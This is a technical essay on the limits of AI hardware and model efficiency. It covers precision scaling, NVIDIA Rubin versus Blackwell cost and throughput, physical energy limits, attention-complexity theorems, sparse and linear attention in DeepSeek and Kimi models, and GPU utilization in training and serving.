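By Dally's account, clipping makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

Dettmers cites his own paper with Luke Zettlemoyer, *The Case for 4-bit Precision* (2022), as evidence that lowering precision will stop producing gains. They ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters to find which precision gives the best accuracy for a fixed total number of bits. For example, a 10-billion-parameter model at 8 bits uses as many bits as a 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Four bits was almost always best, and 3 bits did worse. But they compressed the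 weights after training and kept the inputs at 16 bits, so the result is about memory and doesn't show how well a model can do if developers train it for low precision from the start.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner, Spector and colleagues, 2024), the paper that Dettmers called the most important in a long time, fits a formula to more than 465 training runs. In this formula, lowering precision has an effect like shrinking the model. For weights stored at P bits, the effective number of parameters is N(1 − e^(−P/γ)), where N is the actual number and γ is a fitted constant. Activations and the attention cache contribute similar factors.

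The gains from lowering precision eventually run out. If γ were 2.5 for all three factors, a value chosen only for illustration, a model would keep 88% of its effective parameters at 8 bits, 51% at 4 bits and 17% at 2 bits. Going from 8 to 4 bits would halve the compute and keep slightly more than half of the effective size, so the two changes would roughly cancel out. Going from 4 to 2 bits would halve the compute again but keep only a third of the effective size at 4 bits. Kumar and colleagues estimate that the best precision for training is around 7 or 8 bits. They also found that models trained on more data lose more when compressed after training.

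Later work lowered the precision needed for training. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4 bits. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. Its training error stayed within about 1% of the 8-bit run's for most of training and ended about 1.5% higher. NVIDIA had to keep some layers at higher precision and round some numbers randomly to avoid a systematic bias, so the speedup was less than the format alone would allow.

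The first commercial step below 4 bits looks much like the trade-off between memory use and speed that Dettmers predicted. Rubin can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values shared by 512 weights, which takes 3.125 bits per weight including the table. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this would reduce the memory needed for the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from 1,488 gigabytes to about 1,094. But the chip converts each index to an 8-bit number before multiplying, so it loses the speed of 4-bit arithmetic. The format therefore helps when memory is the bottleneck but slows the chip down when arithmetic is.

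Dally expects to go well below 4 bits and notes that clever coding can store some symbols in less than one bit on average. Such codes save storage, but a chip still has to decode them before it can calculate. Dally also favours logarithmic numbers, which turn multiplication into addition. At 4 bits, their worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for floating point, which is a useful improvement but far smaller than the gain from halving the number of bits again.

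### Vera Rubin as a test

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, keeps Blackwell's main number formats. If lower precision had been the only source of progress, Rubin would barely improve on Blackwell.

NVIDIA publishes no list price for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an owner pays $3.57 per GPU-hour for Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200, including the hardware, electricity and data centre. A Rubin rack therefore costs about $2.25 million a year, compared with $1.49 million for a GB300 rack. The table divides NVIDIA's peak specifications, without sparsity, by those costs.

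| Measure | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | Gain per dollar over GB200 | Gain per dollar over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (teraFLOP/s) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 0.8× | 1.1× |
| 8-bit arithmetic (teraFLOP/s) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 1.8× | 2.3× |
| 4-bit arithmetic (teraFLOP/s) | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 8,000 | 8,000 | 22,000 | 1.4× | 1.8× |

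Rubin followed the GB200 by a little under two years, so a gain of 1.8 times is about 40% a year and 1.4 times is about 20%, neither of which looks like a plateau. The 16-bit row is the exception, because a developer who still trains in 16 bits gets less arithmetic per dollar from Rubin than from the GB200. NVIDIA doubled the tensor cores' speed only at 8 and 4 bits, so part of Rubin's progress comes from shifting the chip towards formats that already existed, which NVIDIA can't do forever.

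The advertised gains are much larger and hard to reconcile with one another:

- NVIDIA (2026), in *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform*, promised ten times the inference throughput and a tenth of the cost per token. Elsewhere, NVIDIA claimed up to ten times the throughput per megawatt for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.
- Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an NVIDIA post, claimed up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 and up to 35 times lower cost per token. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed those results.
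- Asianet Newsable reported SemiAnalysis's own estimate that Rubin would earn 39% more revenue and 42% more profit per gigawatt than the best GB300 setup. The same report gave a gain of up to 67 times in throughput per dollar at one particular speed.

Most of the difference comes from the per-user speed chosen for the comparison. An operator can serve many users at once slowly, producing more tokens in total, or serve a few users quickly. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. Every rack has a speed beyond which it can serve almost nobody. Near the older rack's limit, its output approaches zero, so the newer rack's relative advantage becomes very large.

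Ibarra and colleagues compare Rubin with the GB300 on the model DeepSeek R1. Per megawatt, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens as the GB300 at up to 100 tokens a second per user, four times as many at 200, and 5.4 times as many at 300. At 350, the GB300 could not serve the model. The Rubin data came from the cloud company CoreWeave, which tested a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

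The tenfold claim compares Rubin at about 150 tokens a second with a GB200 running 2025 software. Blackwell's software has improved since then, so a buyer choosing between the two in 2026 would see a smaller gap. The gap also depends on the workload. SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark replays real coding sessions with a median input of 140,000 tokens, which favours Rubin's faster memory, while CoreWeave used single requests with 8,000 tokens of input.

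The 39% figure is lower because an operator can choose the setup that earns the most on each system and doesn't have to run the older rack at its worst speed. Modelled revenue is therefore a better guide to the value of a whole data centre, though it depends on assumed token prices and accounts for power used rather than dollars spent. The larger ratios matter to customers who will pay for very fast answers. In November, NVIDIA (2026) also reported that Rubin led the MLPerf Endpoints v1.0 benchmark for agents, but a lead over competitors doesn't measure progress since Blackwell.

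Blackwell's launch followed the same pattern. SemiAnalysis found that a GB200 rack outperformed the H100 by up to 55 times at 75 tokens a second per user, although the GB200 offers only about 1.8 times as much peak performance per dollar. Much of the difference came from connecting 72 GPUs closely enough to work on one model. Dettmers thinks rack-level gains of this kind are still possible.

### Whether one-time gains can make a trend

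Progress could continue even if every gain happened only once. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt reports Dally's view that each new processor needs "fresh ingredients". Ordinary processors improved for decades in a similar way, as engineers switched to copper wires, then to new insulating materials, then to transistors with a raised fin. Each change could be made only once, but together they kept the trend going.

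The comparison is imperfect because several sources of GPU progress have much closer limits than transistor size did. Those inventions all made transistors smaller, and transistors started out thousands of times larger than atoms. Precision can't fall far below 4 bits, and instruction overhead is already down to 11%.

The sources of past gains could together make GPUs roughly 11 times faster over the next ten years, or 27% a year. This assumes that 2-bit arithmetic doubles speed, sparsity finally doubles it again in practice, smaller transistors add another factor of 2.5, and instruction overhead disappears. By comparison, the thousandfold gain over a decade that Dally described averaged 100% a year. The assumption about 2-bit arithmetic is generous, but the estimate leaves out larger chips, better memory and anything new.

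When an audience member in Singapore doubted that the next decade could match the last, Dally conceded that "some of the easy things have been mined" and that the step after 4 bits would be harder. He still saw room for "a bunch of doublings", some of them from features he couldn't discuss. He has a reason to be optimistic because his employer sells the chips, but he also knows its unreleased designs. Dally and Dettmers agree that the easiest gains are gone but disagree about whether the rest are trivial. Rubin's gains at 8 bits and in memory bandwidth support Dally's view for at least one more generation.

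### How far chips are from the physical limit

Energy sets a firmer limit than any list of features, because a chip that uses less energy per operation can do more within the same power and cooling. Dally describes a small test chip, built by NVIDIA's researchers, that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt on 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros. A GB300 GPU peaks at about 11 trillion per watt, without counting sparsity.

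That ninefold gap overstates what a product could gain. The test chip has no HBM and no links to other GPUs, and it set its record at its lowest voltage. Its clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz, and low voltages generally require slow clocks. A manufacturer who ran a GPU at such a low voltage would save energy but need several times as much silicon for the same speed.

The theoretical ceiling on efficiency is much higher. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the least energy that conventional chips could use by adding up the energy for switching transistors, charging the wires between them and replacing the current that leaks away. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. That is over 400 times the GB300's peak efficiency, so the multiple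 depends on how one measures the efficiency of current chips.

A factor of 200 is between seven and eight doublings, so if efficiency doubled every two years, chips would take about 15 years to reach the ceiling. That is hard to reconcile with a physical end to GPU progress in 2018 or 2027, though engineers may stop making progress well below the physical limit.

The estimate also excludes external memory. In Dally's 45-nanometre figures, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, while reading one 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules. For models that constantly fetch data from that memory, more efficient arithmetic would leave most of the energy use unchanged.

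## Whether the transformer is close to the best possible design

If moving data limits performance more than arithmetic does, the design of a model matters as much as the chip, because the design determines how much data moves. Dettmers sees little left to gain from design either, and calls the transformer "close to physically optimal". If he is right, developers can't make up for stalled chips with a better architecture.

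### What a transformer computes

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, attention updates each vector with information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector on its own.

For attention, the model computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the model adds to the token's vector. In "The dog that chased the cats was tired", this is how information about "dog" reaches the position of "was", five words later. The formula is

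Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with n rows, one per token, and d columns, where d is often 128. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of tokens, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

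There are n² scores, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. The input and output are much smaller, with only about nd numbers each, as *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) points out. For a million tokens and d = 128, each input table has 128 million numbers, but there are a trillion scores. (A language model can skip half of them, because it compares each token only with earlier ones.)

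The feed-forward network multiplies each vector by a large matrix of parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. It handles every position separately, so the computation it needs only doubles when the text doubles in length.

The longer the text, the larger the share of a transformer's computation that goes to attention. In a textbook transformer whose vectors have h numbers, applying one layer's parameters takes about 24h² operations per token. Comparing that token with n earlier ones and mixing their values takes about 4nh more. The two amounts are equal at n = 6h, or roughly 25,000 tokens if h is 4,096. At a million tokens, comparing and mixing takes about 40 times as many operations as everything else. A more efficient form of attention would therefore save little computation in a short chat, but a great deal for an agent that reads a whole codebase.

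### Arithmetic intensity

If Dettmers's physical argument is right, a rival to the transformer would presumably have to either gather less information or do something more complicated without reducing data movement, which uses the most resources.

The standard measure for this kind of argument is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. Every chip has a balance point, which is its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. The imaginary chip described at the start does 10^15 operations and fetches 4 terabytes a second, so its balance point is 250 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of any computation with a lower intensity than that, while the chip's peak arithmetic speed is the limit at higher intensities.

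When that chip generates a token for one user, it fetches each one-byte (8-bit) parameter and does two operations with it. The intensity is 2 operations per byte, less than 1% of the balance point. If the chip serves 125 users at once, it uses each fetched parameter for all of them, and the intensity rises to 250.

Serving more users doesn't raise the intensity of attention, however. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, the chip stores them in a KV cache. Each conversation has its own cache, so more users mean more caches to read. In the original transformer, each 16-bit number in the cache is used in one multiplication and one addition per new token. That is two operations for two bytes, an intensity of 1.

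The cache can also become very large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, uses as its baseline a common configuration that stores eight keys and eight values for every token in every layer. Each key or value consists of 128 16-bit numbers, so each token takes up 4,096 bytes per layer. In a model with 61 layers, a million tokens would take up 250 gigabytes, and the imaginary chip would need 62 milliseconds to read them for each new token, compared with 25 milliseconds to read the model's 100 billion parameters.

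The physical argument therefore partly works against Dettmers's conclusion. Standard attention may be the simplest way to gather information, but it reads the whole cache for every new token, which is about as much data as it could move. If moving data is the main constraint, these reads are an obvious thing to reduce. In each layer of DeepSeek-V4's larger model, 128 sets of queries share a single stored vector, which serves as both key and value. Each stored number is then used in 512 operations instead of two, which raises the arithmetic intensity to roughly 450 operations per byte.

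### Three meanings of "near-optimal"

A design can only be optimal by some measure, and Dettmers doesn't specify one. He could mean any of the following:

- The transformer does nearly the least arithmetic possible.
- It moves nearly the least data possible.
- It learns nearly as much as any design could from a given amount of training compute.

His argument about AGI depends mostly on the claim about learning, but the theorems are all about arithmetic and data movement.

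*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves that computing attention over n tokens takes at least roughly n² time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH is about deciding whether a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables can be made true. Trying every combination of answers takes 2^m steps, and SETH is roughly the conjecture that no method does substantially better on every such formula. It is a stronger version of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either.

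The link to attention is Orthogonal Vectors, the problem of deciding whether any two of n vectors have a dot product of zero. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) states the known result that, under SETH, even a randomized method needs almost n² time to solve it. A fast way to compute attention would break that limit, because one could use the vectors as queries and keys, scaled so that orthogonal pairs score much higher than others, and read off from the output whether such a pair exists.

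The trick only works if the scores are large. For one matching pair to outweigh a million others, its score has to exceed theirs by about 14, since e^14 is about 1.2 million. According to *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026), Alman and Song showed in 2023 that if d grows like log n and the entries of the queries and keys stay well below √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in almost linear time. Once the entries reach that size, the same accuracy takes quadratic time, again assuming SETH. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* goes further, showing that under mild assumptions no algorithm can guarantee useful accuracy on all inputs in substantially less than quadratic time.

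These are strong results, but they apply to the worst possible inputs. Duman Keles and colleagues leave open how hard attention is on average inputs, and a trained model's queries and keys are not chosen to make attention hard to compute. If most of the attention weight falls on a few tokens, a program that finds those tokens can ignore the rest, though this isn't guaranteed to work for every text.

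The same paper also shows how to avoid the quadratic cost by changing what the model computes. Suppose the weight of each value is the product of query and key, without the exponential. The output for query q is then the sum of (q·k)v over all earlier tokens, which equals q times the sum of all the products of k and v. The model can keep that sum as a single d × d table and update it with each new token. For a million tokens and d = 128, this takes almost 8,000 times fewer operations than comparing every pair.

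That is also why the theorems can't settle whether the transformer is the best design. Sorting a million numbers by comparing them takes about 20 million comparisons, and mathematicians can prove that no method does much better. But someone who only wants the largest number doesn't have to sort them, and needs just under a million comparisons. Similarly, a lower bound on the work needed to compute attention doesn't show that a language model has to compute it.

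**Least data movement.** A straightforward program writes the whole table of scores to memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention, the method most developers use, works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's cache. It keeps running totals for the softmax, so it never stores the whole table. FlashAttention moves about n²d²/M numbers in all, where M is how many numbers the cache holds.

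Saha and Ye prove in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* (2024) that no method of computing exact attention can improve on this by more than a constant factor if M is at least d². For smaller caches, they present a better algorithm. *On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes* (2024) extends the result for large caches to the calculations used to adjust the model's parameters during training.

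This is probably the best formal support for the phrase "physically optimal", but it covers only exact attention. *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention* (2026) presents an approximate method that moves about nd/M times less data than FlashAttention. With n = 100,000 tokens, d = 128 and a cache of M = 100,000 numbers, FlashAttention moves about 1.6 billion numbers and the approximate method about 13 million. These figures leave out constant factors, which could be large. The method also replaces the exponential with a polynomial, which works well only if the attention scores are moderate.

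No theorem gives the most that a model could learn from a given amount of compute, so evidence on how close the transformer comes to that limit has to come from experiments. Ideally, researchers would train two designs on the same data with the same compute, tune both equally well and compare the results at several sizes. Few published comparisons come close to this, because companies usually change the design, the data and the training method at once.

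Small changes to attention have already improved training. Softmax weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and models tend to put the surplus on the first token. According to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), Qiu and colleagues reduced the first token's share from 47% to under 5% by multiplying attention's output by learned gates. This also let them train stably at higher learning rates. Gains from such a simple change suggest that the standard formula was not the best available.

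### Reading fewer tokens

DeepSeek's models now use sparse attention, which selects a few earlier tokens and ignores the rest. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small "lightning indexer" that scores all earlier tokens with little compute, using short vectors at 8-bit precision. The model then applies full attention to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At 128,000 tokens, full attention covers about one token in 64.

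DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the cache. In some layers, it merges every 4 tokens into one entry, and an indexer selects 1,024 of these entries to read (512 in the smaller model). In the other layers, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. Both types of layer also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, which preserves the exact wording of recent text. The table shows how much one layer would read for a new token after a million tokens.

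| Design | Entries read in full | Entries the indexer scans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 1,000,000 | none |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,048 | 1,000,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, light compression | 1,152 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, heavy compression | about 7,900 | none |

Computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text, because the indexer has to scan the whole text for each token. By the dimensions DeepSeek gives for V4-Pro, the indexer does about 14 times as many operations as the attention it selects for when the text is a million tokens long, though it does them at 4-bit precision. That is roughly what one would expect from the theorems, which imply that some part of the model has to scan everything but can do so quickly.

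DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the cache. V4-Pro's cache is about 5 gigabytes, or 2% of the 250-gigabyte baseline. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's operations per token and 7% of its cache.

The loss of quality seems small, at least for V3.2. Sparse attention was its only architectural change from its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, and DeepSeek found no substantial decline on short or long texts. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, rated the two about equally. On one independent test of reasoning over long texts, the sparse model scored four points higher. The comparison slightly favours the sparse model, though, because DeepSeek trained it on another 946 billion tokens to adapt it to the new design.

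The drawbacks of V4's compression are harder to measure. The model finds information reliably in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but its accuracy visibly declines beyond that. On a retrieval test with a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, compared with 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores can't isolate the effect of the architecture, since the models differ in many other ways.

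Before the final stages of training, the V4-Flash base model also outscores V3.2's on most tests, even though it uses 13 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 68.3 against 65.5. But DeepSeek also improved the data and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and it credits the gains to all these changes together. The result is evidence of fast progress, but little evidence of how much of that progress came from attention.

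*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tests versions of V3.2's indexer that need less compute, labelled from 1/2 to 1/32. The 1/8 version lost less than one point on each of three long-text benchmarks, which is within the margin of error. The 1/32 version lost 2.7, 8.6 and 29.8 points. Training it to imitate the original indexer reduced those losses to 1.1, 6.4 and 5.2. So even a design that was already sparse could use a good deal less compute before its scores fell noticeably.

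### Keeping a running summary

Linear attention saves more by replacing the cache with the d × d table that results from leaving out the exponential, so its memory use stays constant however long the text gets. But a 128 × 128 table can return exact values for at most 128 independent keys, and after that new entries blur old ones. Earlier versions of linear attention did worse than standard attention even on short texts.

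Newer versions manage the table better. With the "delta rule", the model first looks up what the table S currently returns for a key k, and then corrects the difference from the new value v:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

If β is 1 and k has length 1, the table returns exactly v for that key afterwards. Gates also let old information fade. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the model finer control over this fading and combines these layers with full attention layers, which can still look up exact details.

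Their experiment is the closest of these to a fair test of learning. They trained a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and compared it with a full-attention model trained by the same recipe. The hybrid did better on every task they evaluated, including short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. It reduced the cache by up to 75%, as expected if three layers in four kept no growing cache, and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. In a chart in the report's Chinese translation, *Kimi Linear* (2026), the hybrid scores 51.0 on one benchmark, compared with 47.2 for full attention and 47.9 for another hybrid.

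These results contradict the idea that a design that uses less compute must learn less. But they come from the new design's developers, who tested models much smaller than the leading ones. The scores of 51.0 and 47.2 also don't show how much more compute the full-attention model would have needed to catch up, which is what matters for Dettmers's argument.

State-space models face the same trade-off. They keep a fixed-size state h and update it with each token x by a rule such as h ← Ah + Bx, where A determines what fades and B what enters. The fixed size saves memory but risks losing details, so developers often combine these models with some layers of full attention. Dettmers is right that they address the same problem as attention, but experiments must determine whether they can gain only a little. Kimi Linear is a counterexample to the broad version of his claim, at least for the computing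 resources needed to generate long texts.

### Using fewer parameters for each token

Mixture-of-experts models change the feed-forward part instead. They replace one large network with many small ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each such layer of V4-Pro has 384 experts, of which the router picks 6, plus one more that handles every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. Using all of them would take more than 30 times as much arithmetic.

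The extra parameters are useful mainly for storing knowledge. V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2 on a test of factual questions, while V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 30.1. DeepSeek attributes the gap in knowledge to the difference in size. But both are mixture-of-experts models, so the comparison can't show how much quality V4-Pro loses by not using every parameter.

The saving in arithmetic also makes memory use less efficient, because each expert handles only one token in 64 on average. Balancing memory and arithmetic on the imaginary chip took 125 tokens at a time, but a model like V4-Pro would need about 8,000 if it stored its parameters at 8 bits. This helps explain Dettmers's observation that large models are cheap to run only for companies with many users.

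Sending tokens to experts on other GPUs adds traffic between chips, but this is less of an obstacle than his physical argument might suggest. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro does 6,144 operations for every byte it sends. A GPU running at 5,000 teraFLOP/s would need a connection of about 810 gigabytes a second to send the data without slowing its calculations. DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for this balance, because bandwidth beyond it brings diminishing returns.

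Training is also difficult. DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in V4's training error and traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. DeepSeek found two fixes that worked but doesn't fully understand why.

### Improvements within one family

Dettmers can reply that all of these designs are still transformers, or close relatives. DeepSeek writes that V4 retains the transformer architecture, and Kimi Linear keeps full attention in some of its layers. They all gather information from distant tokens and then transform it locally, as the original transformer did in 2017. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) splits the network into two halves, an encoder and a decoder, and compresses the cache further, but it still relies on sparse attention and experts.

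If "transformer" covers every design that gathers information and then transforms it, Dettmers is probably right that nothing will replace it soon. But the claim then gives his argument little support, because designs within such a broad family can differ greatly in how much computation they need. At a million tokens, V4-Pro reduces operations by a factor of 3.7 compared with the design DeepSeek published about half a year earlier. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for chips, hardware would take more than three years to deliver the same gain.

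The reply is more convincing for short texts. V4-Pro uses a third more parameters per token than V3.2, so it needs more arithmetic on short texts. Developers also do most of their pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, on fairly short passages. DeepSeek started V4 on sequences of 4,000 tokens and gradually extended them to a million. More efficient attention saves little computation at 4,000 tokens, so it can't have reduced the computation needed for pre-training several-fold.

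Agents and reinforcement learning are different, because both involve long texts. The coding sessions in SemiAnalysis's benchmark had a median input of 140,000 tokens, well past the length at which standard attention becomes the largest use of compute. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on V3.2's later training, most of it reinforcement learning, as on pre-training. As developers shift compute towards this work, handling long texts more efficiently will make models cheaper to train as well as to use.

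## How much more existing chips could do

Besides designing models that need less arithmetic, developers can try to get more arithmetic out of the GPUs they already have, which spend much of their time waiting. Fu built much of his reply to Dettmers on this point. According to his employer, Together AI, he estimates that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4, reach about 20% utilization. Utilization is often below 10% when a finished model answers users.

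Fu worked on FlashAttention and knows this subject well. But Together AI sells this kind of expertise, so it benefits if people believe that better software can achieve a great deal. DeepSeek has published enough detail for readers to check his figures.

### Utilization in training

The usual measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU):

MFU = (operations the model needs per token × tokens per second) / (number of GPUs × peak operations per second of each GPU)

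The numerator of MFU counts only the operations the model needs. If a program repeats a calculation to save memory, the repetition keeps the chip busy but doesn't raise MFU.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made with slower links between GPUs to comply with export rules.

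1. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. That comes to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
2. The GPU-hours amount to 9.6 × 10^9 GPU-seconds.
3. Each GPU therefore did about 343 trillion useful operations a second.
4. An H800 peaks at about 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so the MFU is 35% or 17%.

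The rule of six operations leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. With V3's dimensions and passages of 4,000 tokens, these comparisons add about 14%, which raises the result to roughly 390 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek's measurement, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), is 385 trillion. That figure rises to 432 trillion when it includes comparisons with later tokens, which a language model doesn't need.

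| Operations counted | Trillions per second per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Parameters and necessary attention | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Parameters and full attention table | 432 | 44% | 22% |

Published estimates differ mostly because they divide by different peaks. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, divided by the 16-bit peak and got about 37%. DeepSeek uses the same peak for its 39%. Fu's 20% is consistent with dividing by the 8-bit peak.

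Neither peak is quite right, because DeepSeek trained V3 in a mixture of precisions. If the attention comparisons ran at 16 bits and everything else at 8, a perfect program would average about 1,770 trillion operations a second, and V3's utilization would be 22%. So Fu's figure fairly describes how much of the chip this training run left unused.

### How much of the gap developers can close

A training run at 20% utilization could become at most five times as fast on the same chips. V3's training could have become at most 2.6 times as fast, measured against the 16-bit peak, but that figure excludes the doubling available from 8-bit arithmetic. That doubling can be counted as higher utilization or as a gain from lower precision, but not both. The gain from 4-bit training, which Fu also recommends, can likewise be counted only once. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* describes a test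 in which 4-bit training ran 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit training.

The practical limit is well below fivefold. DeepSeek divided V3's layers among groups of GPUs that work like an assembly line. Each training step took 19.9 seconds, and GPUs sat idle for about 2.1 of them while the line filled or emptied. Up to 20 of each chip's 132 streaming multiprocessors also passed data between GPUs instead of calculating. Removing both losses would make training at most about 30% faster and raise utilization from 19% to about 26% of the 8-bit peak.

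Some of the remaining loss comes from the chip's design. DeepSeek's 8-bit training relies on scale factors for small groups of numbers, as NVFP4 does. The H800's tensor cores can't apply these factors, so the chip has to move partial results to its ordinary arithmetic circuits, which takes time. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build the scaling into the tensor cores, and cited Blackwell as a chip that does this. Developers who want that improvement have to buy new hardware.

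Developers can also design the model to suit the hardware. In DeepSeek's servers, the links between GPUs in the same machine carry about four times as much data as the links between machines. Each token in V3 goes to 8 of 256 experts, which could be on 8 different machines. DeepSeek therefore restricts each token to experts on at most 4 machines. It sends the token once to each machine, then uses the faster internal links to pass it to the experts there. This halves the worst-case traffic on the slower links.

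Fu and Dettmers are partly describing the same fact. Much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity is idle because data doesn't arrive in time, which is Dettmers's complaint. Fu's examples show that engineers can work around some of this, but we can't tell from the amount of idle capacity how much of it they can use.

OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* suggests that such capable companies left so much computing capacity unused because the waste made commercial sense. In its example, a laboratory can train a model in three months for $100 million or in eight months for $10 million, and it chooses the first because arriving early brings customers, staff and investors. If that's right, utilization should improve as GPUs become harder to get. But the numbers in the example are hypothetical. DeepSeek's engineers also had only about two thousand GPUs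 and strong reasons to economize, and they still reached only about 20% utilization.

Developers can make this gain only once, whatever its size. If AI's need for computing keeps doubling every 6 to 10 months, a fivefold gain would cover 14 to 23 months of growth, and a more plausible twofold gain would cover 6 to 10. That could extend scaling beyond the one or two years Dettmers expects, but not indefinitely.

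### Utilization when models answer users

Fu's single-digit figure for running models is about right for one half of the work. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each of DeepSeek's H800s generated 1,850 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter, that is 137 trillion operations a second, or 7% of the 8-bit peak. When reading prompts, each GPU processed 4,026 new tokens a second, which is 15%. (These figures leave out attention, so actual utilization was somewhat higher.)

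Low MFU is weaker evidence of untapped performance in text generation than in training, because memory bandwidth often limits generation speed and software can't increase that bandwidth. When bandwidth is the limit, engineers have to get more tokens from each memory read to raise output.

V3 does this with multi-token prediction. The model predicts one extra token ahead, then checks that prediction while it generates the next token. DeepSeek found that 80% to 90% of these predictions were correct. At 85%, each pass through the parameters produces 1.85 tokens on average, which is consistent with the 1.8-fold speedup DeepSeek measured. The checking uses otherwise idle arithmetic circuits, so the technique helps less when a chip already serves many users at once.

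Engineers can also avoid repeating work. Many prompts begin with text that the system has already processed, such as standard instructions or the earlier part of a conversation. DeepSeek stores the results, and found that 56.3% of its prompt tokens were already in storage. This raised the number of prompt tokens each GPU could handle from 4,026 to 9,213 a second. Utilization doesn't capture this kind of saving, and the fivefold cap doesn't apply to it, because the chip does the same amount of arithmetic but needs less of it for each prompt.

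### Faster software on the same chips

In the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) measured how quickly software improves after a new model comes out. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly from its release in late April until early June.

Software changes alone raised the output of NVIDIA's B200 1.7-fold, from 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt to nearly 500,000, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. On the B300, output tripled in less than a week. Engineers replaced the separate small programs for each expert with one program that handles them together, and they spread the experts over four GPUs instead of eight.

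AMD's MI355X improved more than a hundredfold in 26 days, mostly because it started so badly. On the first day, it gave each user only one or two tokens a second, since many operations ran on slow, general-purpose code. At first, the chip also couldn't use the model's 4-bit format, so part of the later gain came from switching from 8 to 4 bits. The hundredfold gain is good evidence that poor software can waste nearly all of a chip's capacity, but we can't infer much from it about chips that already run well.

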